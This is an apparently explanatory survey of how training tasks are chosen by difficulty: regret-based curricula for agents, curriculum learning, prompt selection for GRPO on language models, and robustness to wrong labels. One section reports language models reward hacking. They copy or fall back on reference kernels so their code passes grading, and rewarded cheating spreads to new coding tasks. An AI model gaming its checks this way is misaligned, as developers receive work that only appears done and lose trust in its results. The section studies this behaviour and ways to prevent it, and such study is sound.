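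In a separate set of mazes, the sampler moved from easier to harder ones without information about their difficulty. On the most difficult set, it took about 4,000 updates to find this order. The agent trained on only 6,000 mazes but did better on new ones than an agent trained on mazes sampled uniformly from all roughly 4 billion possible mazes.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still use PLR to decide which stored tasks an agent should practice again.

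### Do the scores measure regret?

Later versions of PLR replaced its score with estimates of regret. One, MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has achieved on a task and subtracts the critic's predictions. Another, positive value loss (PVL), averages the critic's errors but counts only those where the result was better than predicted. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these estimates pick out useful tasks.

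Rutherford and colleagues used a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, guided by laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 tasks spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, then compared the tasks' MaxMC, PVL and learnability scores. MaxMC was unrelated to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. PVL was weakly related to learnability, but so noisy that it often ranked solved tasks as highly as useful ones. The researchers suspect that the critic predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

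The consequence is visible in the tasks that each method stored for training. ACCEL extends PLR by also making random changes to high-scoring tasks. The last row shows Sampling For Learnability (SFL), a method that Rutherford and colleagues propose.

| Tasks | Agent's mean success rate | Mean learnability (at most 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 69% | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
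| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selected by SFL | 59% | 0.22 |

Methods meant to find the agent's weaknesses had mostly stored tasks that it could already do, with hardly more learnability than random ones.

SFL directly measures p, the agent's success rate on a task. By default, it runs the agent on 5,000 random tasks after every 50 training rounds and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). The rationale is that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement. Half of each training batch comes from these 1,000 tasks and half from new random tasks.

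### Testing agents on their own worst tasks

Researchers had usually tested such agents on a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues instead ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable tasks and picked the fraction α of tasks where its success rate was lowest. They reran the agent on those tasks and reported its average success rate in the new runs, which is CVaR at level α.

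The second run corrects for bad luck in the first. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. If it attempted each of 10,000 tasks ten times, it would succeed only about 58% of the time on the 1% of tasks with the lowest scores. In a second run on those tasks, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

In the single-robot test, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of tasks, but SFL did better on the worst tasks over a wide range of α. In simple mazes, most methods performed about equally well on the hand-designed tests, but SFL was again clearly better on the worst random mazes. SFL also beat PLR and random sampling in a meta-RL test in which the rules and goals changed from task to task.

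Choosing tasks by regret worked well when Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it. They restricted the sampler to solvable tasks and chose those with the lowest success rates, and the agent matched SFL. The same rule performed poorly when they put the impossible tasks back. The problem therefore seems to be the estimates of regret rather than regret as a goal.

Excluding solved and impossible tasks accounts for part of SFL's advantage. A version that gave equal scores to all tasks with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 still beat the earlier methods, but by less than SFL did. In the robot test, favoring tasks with success rates around 60% worked best, while favoring those around 99% worked badly.

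The extra attempts slow training somewhat. In the robot test, SFL took 46 minutes to make the same number of updates that PLR made in 42, so Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer updates to keep the comparison fair. They also limit the method to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the outcome. An agent would always have a 50% success rate at guessing a coin toss, so the task would keep the highest possible learnability even though there is nothing to learn. Selecting prompts by pass rate applies a similar idea to language models.

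### Regret as a remedy for goal misgeneralization

An agent may also fail rare tasks because it has learned the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that learns to find cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the first mouse still navigates competently, but it goes to the corner.

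Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and the return is always between 0 and 1. Always going to the corner then gives an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may stop at this behavior. But if the trainer minimizes the highest regret, the rarity of mazes with the cheese elsewhere doesn't reduce the weight of the regret in them.

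Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the agent can see which task it is in, so some policy has zero regret on every task. If a policy's highest regret is within ε of the minimum, its regret is at most ε on every task, so its average return is within ε of the best possible, however often each task comes up in use. The same assumption also rules out the false expectations that oversampling can create.

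The experiments used three environments. The last column shows roughly how common the rare tasks had to be for agents trained on randomly chosen tasks to learn the intended goal.

| Environment | Usual tasks | Rare tasks | Wrong goal | Share of rare tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish usually apart | Reach the dish | 1% |
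| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys, even unneeded ones | 10% |

When PLR and ACCEL scored tasks by regret, they usually increased the share of rare tasks in training. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when the rare tasks made up 1%. ACCEL with exactly calculated regret was highly robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of rare tasks tested, down to 0.001%.

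This extra practice did not noticeably harm ordinary behavior. In both cheese environments, agents trained with any of these methods still earned high returns on the usual tasks. In Keys and Chests, however, agents trained only on the rare tasks did worse on the usual ones.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train, but longer training on random tasks was not a substitute. In Cheese on a Dish, extending random training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps helped when 0.1% of the tasks were rare. When the share of rare tasks was lower, the extended random training was still less effective than most regret-based methods trained for 200 million steps.

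In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when the trainer estimated regret instead of calculating it exactly. The trainer treated the highest return ever achieved on a task as the best possible return. When chests are scarce, an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, so the estimate of the best return is too low and the task's regret is underestimated.

The methods also need some way to encounter the rare tasks. When no training maze had the cheese away from the corner, PLR could not find one. ACCEL could, but only if its random changes included moving the cheese. The reward must also be correct in the rare tasks, and it may not be if the developer never thought of them.

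### Easy examples before hard ones

Curriculum learning presents easy examples early in training and adds harder ones later. According to *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), Bengio and colleagues (2009), who did the best-known work on it, ranked examples by the loss of a model trained beforehand. Later experiments gave conflicting results, and in some, starting with the hardest examples worked just as well.

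Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether the order of training images matters. They ranked the images by difficulty, started training on part of the dataset, and added the rest according to a schedule. For each of 180 schedules, they compared easiest-first, hardest-first and random orders. The random order was a control that separated the effect of ordering by difficulty from the effect of starting with a smaller dataset.

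None of the three orders gave a significant benefit with ordinary training. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore made 540 ordinary runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and found that the schedules had no advantage over the best group.

The easiest-first order helped when training was very short. On CIFAR-100, it made no difference with 17,600 training steps, but it improved accuracy with 1,760 and improved it further with 352. At 352 steps, the random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from using fewer images at first.

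Easy-to-hard training also helped when Wu and colleagues gave 20% to 80% of the images random labels. But the best schedules for 20% and 60% noise left out the mislabeled images throughout training, so the benefit there came from never using those images rather than from saving them for later. Hardest-first training did not help in either case, and with noisy labels it would start with many of the mislabeled images.

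A small experiment also found that order had little effect on the best result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a language model to design neural networks, using examples ordered by similarity. Random order matched the planned order's best score at three of five stages, and the planned order was clearly better at only one. However, random order was less stable, and after one pass through the data none of the model's 15 designs worked.

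### An even spread of difficulty

A trainer can also favor neither easy nor hard tasks. Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, tested this in few-shot learning, where a model must distinguish five new kinds of image after seeing one or five examples of each. They measured a task's difficulty by the model's loss on it. Difficulty roughly followed a bell curve, with most tasks near the middle.

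They reweighted the tasks to imitate different sampling rules. The uniform rule gives every level of difficulty the same total weight, so a task of average difficulty counts about half as much as usual, and a task two standard deviations easier or harder counts about 3.6 times as much. The hard rule spreads the weight evenly over the harder half of the range, and the easy rule spreads it evenly over the easier half.

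The comparison covered 24 combinations of learning method, network, dataset and number of examples. Each accuracy in the table is an average, calculated from the results on new tasks across the 12 combinations with the same number of examples. The last column shows how often each rule was best or statistically tied for best.

| Tasks emphasized | Accuracy, one example of each kind | Accuracy, five examples of each kind | Among the best, out of 24 |
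|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary sampling) | 52.0% | 65.9% | 10 |
| Easy | 51.6% | 65.9% | 4 |
| Hard | 49.5% | 67.4% | 4 |
| Uniform difficulty | 52.5% | 69.2% | 19 |

An easy-to-hard order was among the best in nine combinations and averaged 67.8% with five examples of each kind.

Emphasizing hard tasks lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations when the model had one example of each kind of image, but raised it in 8 of the 12 when it had five. Arnold and colleagues note that a single example is more likely to be unrepresentative. A task with one example may therefore be hard because that example is misleading, in which case practicing on it teaches the model little about the kinds of image it has to recognize.

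The uniform rule balances hard tasks with easy ones, which Arnold and colleagues think keeps the model from neglecting either. These figures are averages over ordinary test tasks, so they don't show which rule is best for the hardest ones. A version that estimated difficulty during training also worked well on unfamiliar subjects such as birds, flowers, aircraft and textures. It was significantly better than ordinary sampling in 49 of 64 comparisons and worse in three.

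## Experiments on reinforcement learning for language models

Developers train language models to reason by having them practice on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. A hard task here is a prompt with a low pass rate, which is the share of the model's answers to that prompt that are correct. The model may learn nothing from a prompt it never solves, however often the prompt comes up.

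Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Each update has four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to each prompt, usually between four and 16.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.
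4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model.

The group's mean reward takes the place of a critic.

### Which prompts give a learning signal

If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With eight answers and a pass rate of p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

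| Pass rate | Chance that eight answers are mixed | Average number of groups needed to get a mixed one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% or 99.5% | 4% | 25 |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.0 |

When a group of answers to a hard prompt includes both correct and wrong ones, each correct answer gets a larger advantage than it would on an easier prompt. With one correct answer in eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. When half the answers are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1.

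Some versions of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation. For these, *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) derives a mean squared advantage of p(1 − p), the same formula as learnability in the experiments on agents. It is about 13 times as large at a pass rate of 50% as at 2%. With the division, the mean squared advantage is 1 in every mixed group, so the average is higher for a 50% prompt than for a 2% prompt only because its groups are more often mixed, and the ratio falls to about 6.6. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore already gives extra weight to very hard prompts, but also to very easy ones.

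Reweighting can't help with a prompt whose pass rate is exactly zero, because a zero advantage stays zero whatever its weight. More attempts help only if the model has some chance of success.

### Training on the hardest tenth

Collecting problems with reliable answers is expensive, so Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which problems a developer should choose if they can afford only a tenth of them. They used GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school math problems for training. Before training, the model attempted each problem five times. They then trained separate copies on the tenth with the lowest success rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth from around the median, and a random tenth. Every run had 1,000 updates, each using one problem and eight answers to it, so each problem came up about 1.3 times on average.

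The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Medium tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The gap between the hardest and easiest problems was large for the first three models. But random selection is the better comparison for oversampling, and the hardest tenth beat it by only about 1 to 5 points. The advantage was 4 to 15 points on a second task, tracking objects as people swapped them, but those results are less reliable because the task had only about 12 training problems per run and 125 test questions.

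Pikus and colleagues attribute the advantage to mixed groups. For Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, 29.5% of updates had mixed answers when training used the hardest problems, compared with 18.4% for random problems and 7.8% for the easiest. Across models and tasks, runs with more mixed groups tended to gain more. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on GSM8K the medium problems produced more mixed groups than the random ones for all four models, yet three of the models gained less from them. A random tenth also covers a wider range of difficulty, which may have helped.

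The hardest tenth succeeded despite the calculation that favors pass rates of 50%, possibly because the trainer chose the problems only once, before training. The model may soon always solve problems that start near 50%, while harder problems reach the middle of the range later. The model could probably also solve many of the hardest problems occasionally. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of failing all five initial attempts, but a 57% chance of producing both correct and incorrect answers in a group of eight.

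Another experiment left out only the problems that the untrained model already solved at least a quarter of the time. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B reached 84% accuracy after training on the remaining 409 problems, compared with 77% after training on all 1,000. Phi-4 reached 92% instead of 85%, and Qwen3-8B 86% instead of 85%. On the object-tracking task, leaving out the easier problems raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 7 points and Phi-4's by 1, but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 3.

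### What the low starting scores imply

To gain 39.4 points, Qwen3-14B must have started at 60.6% or lower, which is a poor score on grade-school math for an instruction-tuned model of its size. The grading program extracted the final number from each answer and required an exact match, so it could mark a correct solution wrong if the model formatted the result unexpectedly or ran out of space.

If many of the failures were of this kind, the training may mainly have taught the models to finish their answers and present them properly. The "hardest" problems would then partly be those where the models most often left answers unfinished or badly presented. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest this, since it gained 36.5 points from training on the problems it already solved most often, which are unlikely to have taught it much new math. The gains alone don't show how much presentation contributed,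 and a developer whose model already answers in the right form may see much less benefit.

Pikus and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to much harder problems. Each copy of Qwen3-4B made eight attempts at each of 15 questions from AIME 2025, a competition for strong high school students. The copy trained on the hardest tenth of problems solved 40.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 33.3% for the untrained model and for the copies trained on easy or random problems. The difference is one question, so the test is very weak evidence of better generalization.

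### Transfer between levels of difficulty

Average accuracy on a test set can hide a decline on easy questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked for such effects by measuring each level of difficulty separately. They took the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

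probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 2 higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the formula to all the results gives a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate the reference answers from one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The models usually improved most on groups next to the one they had trained on. The improvement shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, the models sometimes did worse than before training.

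Training on easy questions transferred poorly to hard ones, and training on hard questions transferred poorly to easy ones. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, training on the easiest questions helped with groups of slightly harder questions but not with the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the models worse on easy ones. GSM8K was a partial exception, with moderate transfer for the Qwen models but little for the Llama models.

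These results don't directly contradict those of Pikus and colleagues, whose models learned from their own attempts instead of imitating reference answers. Imitation may teach a model things specific to the examples, such as facts or a style of answering. Kordi and colleagues also trained on only one difficulty level at a time, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a trainer oversamples hard questions but keeps the others. Still, it shows that good results on hard questions don't guarantee good results on easy ones, so both need testing.

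Difficulty mattered much less in an experiment on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which the student generates its own answers. Training raises the probability of each word the student chose if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it otherwise. The student therefore gets a training signal even when all its answers are wrong.

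Students reached almost the same accuracy whether they trained on 25,000 math problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that it had never solved, or a random 25,000. Selecting problems by the student's own results also made little difference. One student averaged 41.4% on six math tests whether it trained on all the problems, only those it never solved in four attempts, or only those it always solved. Dropping only the problems it always solved raised its average to 42.0%. The same change raised a second student's average from 52.4% to 52.8%.

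This supports the view that in GRPO, a prompt's difficulty matters largely because it determines how often the model's answers are mixed, with some right and some wrong. When the training signal doesn't depend on mixed answers, hard problems seem to lose most of their advantage.

### Group DRO for prompts

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, adapted group DRO to prompts. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, forms the groups during training and keeps changing them:

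1. Each time a prompt comes up, record whether at least one of eight answers is correct, and average these results over the prompt's recent appearances.
2. Assign the prompt to one of ten bins according to this average. Bin 0 covers averages below 10%, bin 1 those from 10% to 20%, and so on.
3. Keep a running average of the training loss in each bin, and calculate the bin's weight as the exponential of a multiple of that average.
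4. Multiply the advantages of each prompt's answers by the weight of its bin.

This method reweights the bins rather than oversampling them. It replaces the original group DRO's sum of past losses with a running average, so a bin's weight falls sooner after its loss falls.

Panaganti and colleagues also tested Rollout-GDRO, which doesn't change the weights but samples more answers for some bins and fewer for others, while keeping the average at about four per prompt. Their analysis suggests making the number of answers proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin's updates, so a bin with four times the variance gets twice as many answers.

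They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,000 math problems. In the table, average accuracy is the mean of the six reported test scores, and the last three columns show how often at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, Prompt-GDRO | Average accuracy, Rollout-GDRO | One of eight correct, GRPO | One of eight correct, Prompt-GDRO | One of eight correct, Rollout-GDRO |
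|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.8% | 29.7% | 30.0% | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 38.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 43.6% | 46.9% | 46.1% | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Prompt-GDRO raised average accuracy by 3 to 6 points and the chance of at least one correct answer by 5 to 7 points. (Panaganti and colleagues report the latter gains as relative increases of 9% to 13% over GRPO.) In a smaller test, Prompt-GDRO also raised accuracy on the worst group of problems from 33.9% to 39.6%. Emphasizing difficult prompts did not lower average performance here, perhaps because ordinary GRPO uses so many of its updates on prompts that provide no training signal. Rollout-GDRO did about as well without changing the prompt weights, so collecting more answers where they are informative may be as useful as giving those answers more weight.

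Prompt-GDRO's weight settled on hard prompts that the model sometimes solved, rather than on the hardest ones. These prompts were in bins 6 to 8, where at least one of eight answers is correct 60% to 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a single answer is correct about 11% to 25% of the time. One caption in the paper contradicts this definition of the bins by describing bin 0 as containing solved tasks. If the bins do run in the opposite direction, a single answer would be correct about 1% to 6% of the time, so the prompts would still be hard but sometimes solved.

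The loss that determines the weights helps explain this. Panaganti and colleagues calculate it from the advantages, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. When every answer to a prompt fails, the advantages are zero and only the penalty is left. The loss on such a prompt can therefore be low, whereas a classifier has a high loss on an image it gets badly wrong.

### Favoring intermediate pass rates

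Other methods select prompts with a pass rate near 50%. Fatemi's method ranks problems by p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and trains on those at the top. Problems that the model always or never solves go into separate pools, and every ten updates the trainer retests one solved problem and three unsolved ones. This finds problems the model has forgotten how to solve and ones it has started to solve. An eighth of the batches are random.

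Fatemi tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 math problems for 250 updates. The model almost always scored higher on both an ordinary and a difficult math test than one trained on uniformly sampled problems. But the experiment was small and stopped early, so it doesn't show whether uniform sampling would have caught up.

In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) stored prompts with pass rates between 25% and 75% and reused those closest to 50%, for up to three quarters of each batch. A prompt had to wait ten updates before its next use and could be reused at most 15 times. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose faster at first than with ordinary sampling but then leveled off, and both methods reached about the same accuracy in the end. Baroian and Berger think they reused prompts too aggressively. They warn that if a model trains only on prompts of intermediate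 difficulty, it could forget problems it has already solved, and problems it can't solve yet might never enter training.

*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of estimating which prompts have a success rate near 50%, using a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most sped up training but added little final accuracy. On a test of 500 math problems, random selection reached 67.4% and the six methods reached 67.9% to 69.8%. The table compares random selection with the method that uses the paper's own estimates. Level 5 has the hardest problems.

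| Prompts in training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.4% | 80.0% | 77.1% | 66.4% | 45.5% | 67.4% |
| Estimated pass rate near 50% | 90.7% | 82.2% | 82.9% | 71.1% | 43.3% | 69.8% |

Accuracy rose most at levels 3 and 4 and fell slightly at level 5. Some of the other estimates gave better results at level 5, up to 49.0%, so the drop may be due to chance. But a method that improves the average by training on intermediate prompts doesn't necessarily improve the worst cases. Baroian and Berger caution against relying on the Qwen2.5-Math family alone, because it gains accuracy so easily that results often don't carry over to other models.

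Zhou and colleagues conclude that selecting prompts isn't enough. Their full method still favors intermediate prompts but keeps some easy and hard ones. It samples more answers to the hard prompts and rewards short correct answers to the easy ones. This improved accuracy on hard problems and shortened the answers to easy ones.

Finding prompts of intermediate difficulty can itself take a lot of compute. One method samples answers to a large set of candidates and discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong. At a pass rate of 2%, this takes about 54 answers for each usable group of eight. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model to predict pass rates from the results on all earlier prompts. Like PDTS in the experiments on agents, this method favors variety within each batch.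 It trained up to twice as fast as uniform sampling, and matched or beat the sample-and-discard method with up to 69% fewer sampled answers.

### Cheating on tasks that are too hard

Hard tasks may also teach a model to cheat by finding answers that pass the check without solving the problem. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Each task came with a slower reference program. A kernel scored 0 if its results were wrong and 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference if they were correct.

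In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often cheated by copying the reference program or wrapping its own code so that the reference would run if that code failed. Baronio and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO calculates advantages. If the model can't write a correct kernel, the copied ones may be the only answers with a positive score.

Suppose one of 16 answers is a copy and the other 15 fail. The copy then has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of that size. A copy is about as fast as the reference, so it scores 1.3. If the model could write correct kernels that ran twice as fast, each of those would score 2.3. In a group with 12 such kernels, one copy and three failures, the mean score would be 1.8, so the copy would be below average and training would discourage it.

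*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the general pattern trait hitchhiking and describes it with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to how it varies with reproductive success. In a simulation of GRPO, a trait that earned no reward itself became more common if it tended to occur in successful answers and less common if it tended to occur in unsuccessful ones. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread.

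By the same logic, a cheat can start out very rare. If it occurs in one answer in 1,000, it will appear in about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers. On impossible tasks, it will nearly always be the only success in its group. Oversampling such tasks gives the model more chances to find the cheat, without adding honest successes to compete with it.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model of 32 billion parameters, but some cheating remained. On tasks that called for combining several operations into one kernel, the model combined only the simple ones and left the most important operation to the reference library. They then scored any answer that used the library's functions this way as zero. The drop in cheating after the switch fits the explanation that tasks beyond a model's ability encourage cheating, but they changed the model rather than testing one model on tasks of varying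 difficulty. The remaining cheating shows that a gap in the checks can be enough to lead even a more capable model to cheat.

Tasks that were too easy also caused problems. When Baronio and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on easy tasks, its reward soon stopped rising. They considered it critical to include both easier and harder tasks in each batch, although they again changed the model and the tasks at the same time.

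Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. They then evaluated it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. The cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks and only slightly on another. Models that had first learned a written rule against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat on coding tasks.

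Khursheed and colleagues deliberately made every training task cheatable and didn't vary the tasks' difficulty, so their result shows that rewarded cheating can spread to new tasks, but not that hard tasks cause it. When a developer oversamples hard coding problems, the danger depends on how often the model can solve them honestly and whether it can pass the tests by cheating.

The variety of the tasks may also matter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A narrow set of hard tasks might therefore favor tricks that work only on those tasks, while a broader set could encourage a general tendency to pursue whatever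 the grader rewards. More variety could help a model learn skills that carry over to new problems, but training would still need checks that the model can't fool.

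## Measurement studies of which tasks are hard

Trainers usually identify hard tasks by a high loss or a low pass rate. But a model can do badly on a task for several reasons, and extra practice doesn't help with all of them. The task may be hard but learnable, like recognizing a duck in a forest. The label may be wrong, so a correct answer counts as a mistake. The task may be ambiguous, so people would disagree about the answer. The task may be impossible, like a maze with an unreachable goal. Or the model may have been unlucky in the few attempts the trainer measured.

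### Wrong labels among a model's mistakes

Suppose a dataset has two classes and 1,000 examples, of which 50 have the wrong label. A model that predicts the true class 95% of the time makes about 47.5 real mistakes on the other 950. It also contradicts about 47.5 of the 50 wrong labels, because it is right about those examples. Half of its apparent errors are therefore caused by wrong labels. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

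| Accuracy on the true class | Real mistakes | Wrong labels contradicted | Wrong labels as a share of apparent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 98% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

Sampling hard examples therefore becomes less effective as the model improves. This is one reason to list the model's mistakes early in training, as Just Train Twice does. The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on both kinds of example and hasn't memorized the wrong labels. Large networks eventually do memorize them.

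### Boosting with wrong labels

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared AdaBoost with other methods, including single decision trees and bagging. AdaBoost gives more weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong, while bagging trains many trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. On 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than a single tree on 17 and never significantly worse.

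Dietterich then changed some labels at random in nine of the datasets. The table shows each method's wins, losses and ties.

| Labels changed | AdaBoost against a single tree | Bagging against a single tree | Bagging against AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 | 0–5–4 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 | 5–1–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 | 6–0–3 |

AdaBoost had already lost its advantage when 5% of the labels were changed. On a medical dataset with 20% wrong labels, the mislabeled examples soon had half the total weight, so each counted about four times as much as a correctly labeled one. Many of the later trees did little better than guessing. Melville, Shah and colleagues (2004) note in *Experiments on Ensembles with Missing and Noisy Data* that earlier experiments had also found boosting quite sensitive to wrong labels and bagging fairly robust to them.

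### Outliers in robust optimization

DRO over individual examples has the same weakness. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on COMPAS, a set of about 5,000 criminal records, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. Minimizing CVaR gave lower accuracy than minimizing the average loss, both overall and on the worst demographic group, and the accuracy fluctuated during training.

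To test whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. CVaR training then became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, CVaR training became much worse again, while average-loss training became only slightly worse. They acknowledge that the deleted examples probably included some that were hard but correctly labeled, so the experiment with flipped labels is the cleaner evidence.

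The correction, DORO, adds one step to DRO. In each batch, it discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 200, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it discards the two examples with the highest losses and trains on roughly the next 20. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
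| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

On CivilComments, DORO also recovered some of the average accuracy that CVaR lost. The average was 92.0% with average-loss training, 89.1% with CVaR and 90.5% with DORO. But Zhai and colleagues chose the settings using group labels in the validation data, and found no satisfactory way to choose them without those labels.

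DORO can't distinguish a wrong label from a rare case that is truly hard. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so ignoring the 1% of examples with the highest loss could in principle remove the whole group. In one comparison on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO ignored 0.5% of the data (ε = 0.005) and fell when it ignored more. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the data is noise.

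A smoother form of DRO still tends to overemphasize outliers, so *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds filtering similar to DORO's. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even to estimate a mean from contaminated data.

### Maps of a dataset

How an example's loss changes during training can help separate these cases, which a single loss value can't do. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability a language model gave each example's label after every pass through the data. They call the mean of these probabilities "confidence" and the standard deviation "variability". If the probabilities after four passes are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, confidence is 0.55 and variability is about 0.30.

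Most examples had high confidence and low variability, which makes them easy to learn. Those with low confidence and low variability were hard to learn, because the model consistently gave the label a low probability. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with high variability ambiguous, meaning that the probability the model gave the label fluctuated during training, whether or not a person would find the examples unclear.

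They then trained new models on a third of the data at a time. In WinoGrande, one of their datasets, the task is to decide which of two names or nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The last column shows accuracy on a similar test that other researchers created separately.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Easiest third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
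| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

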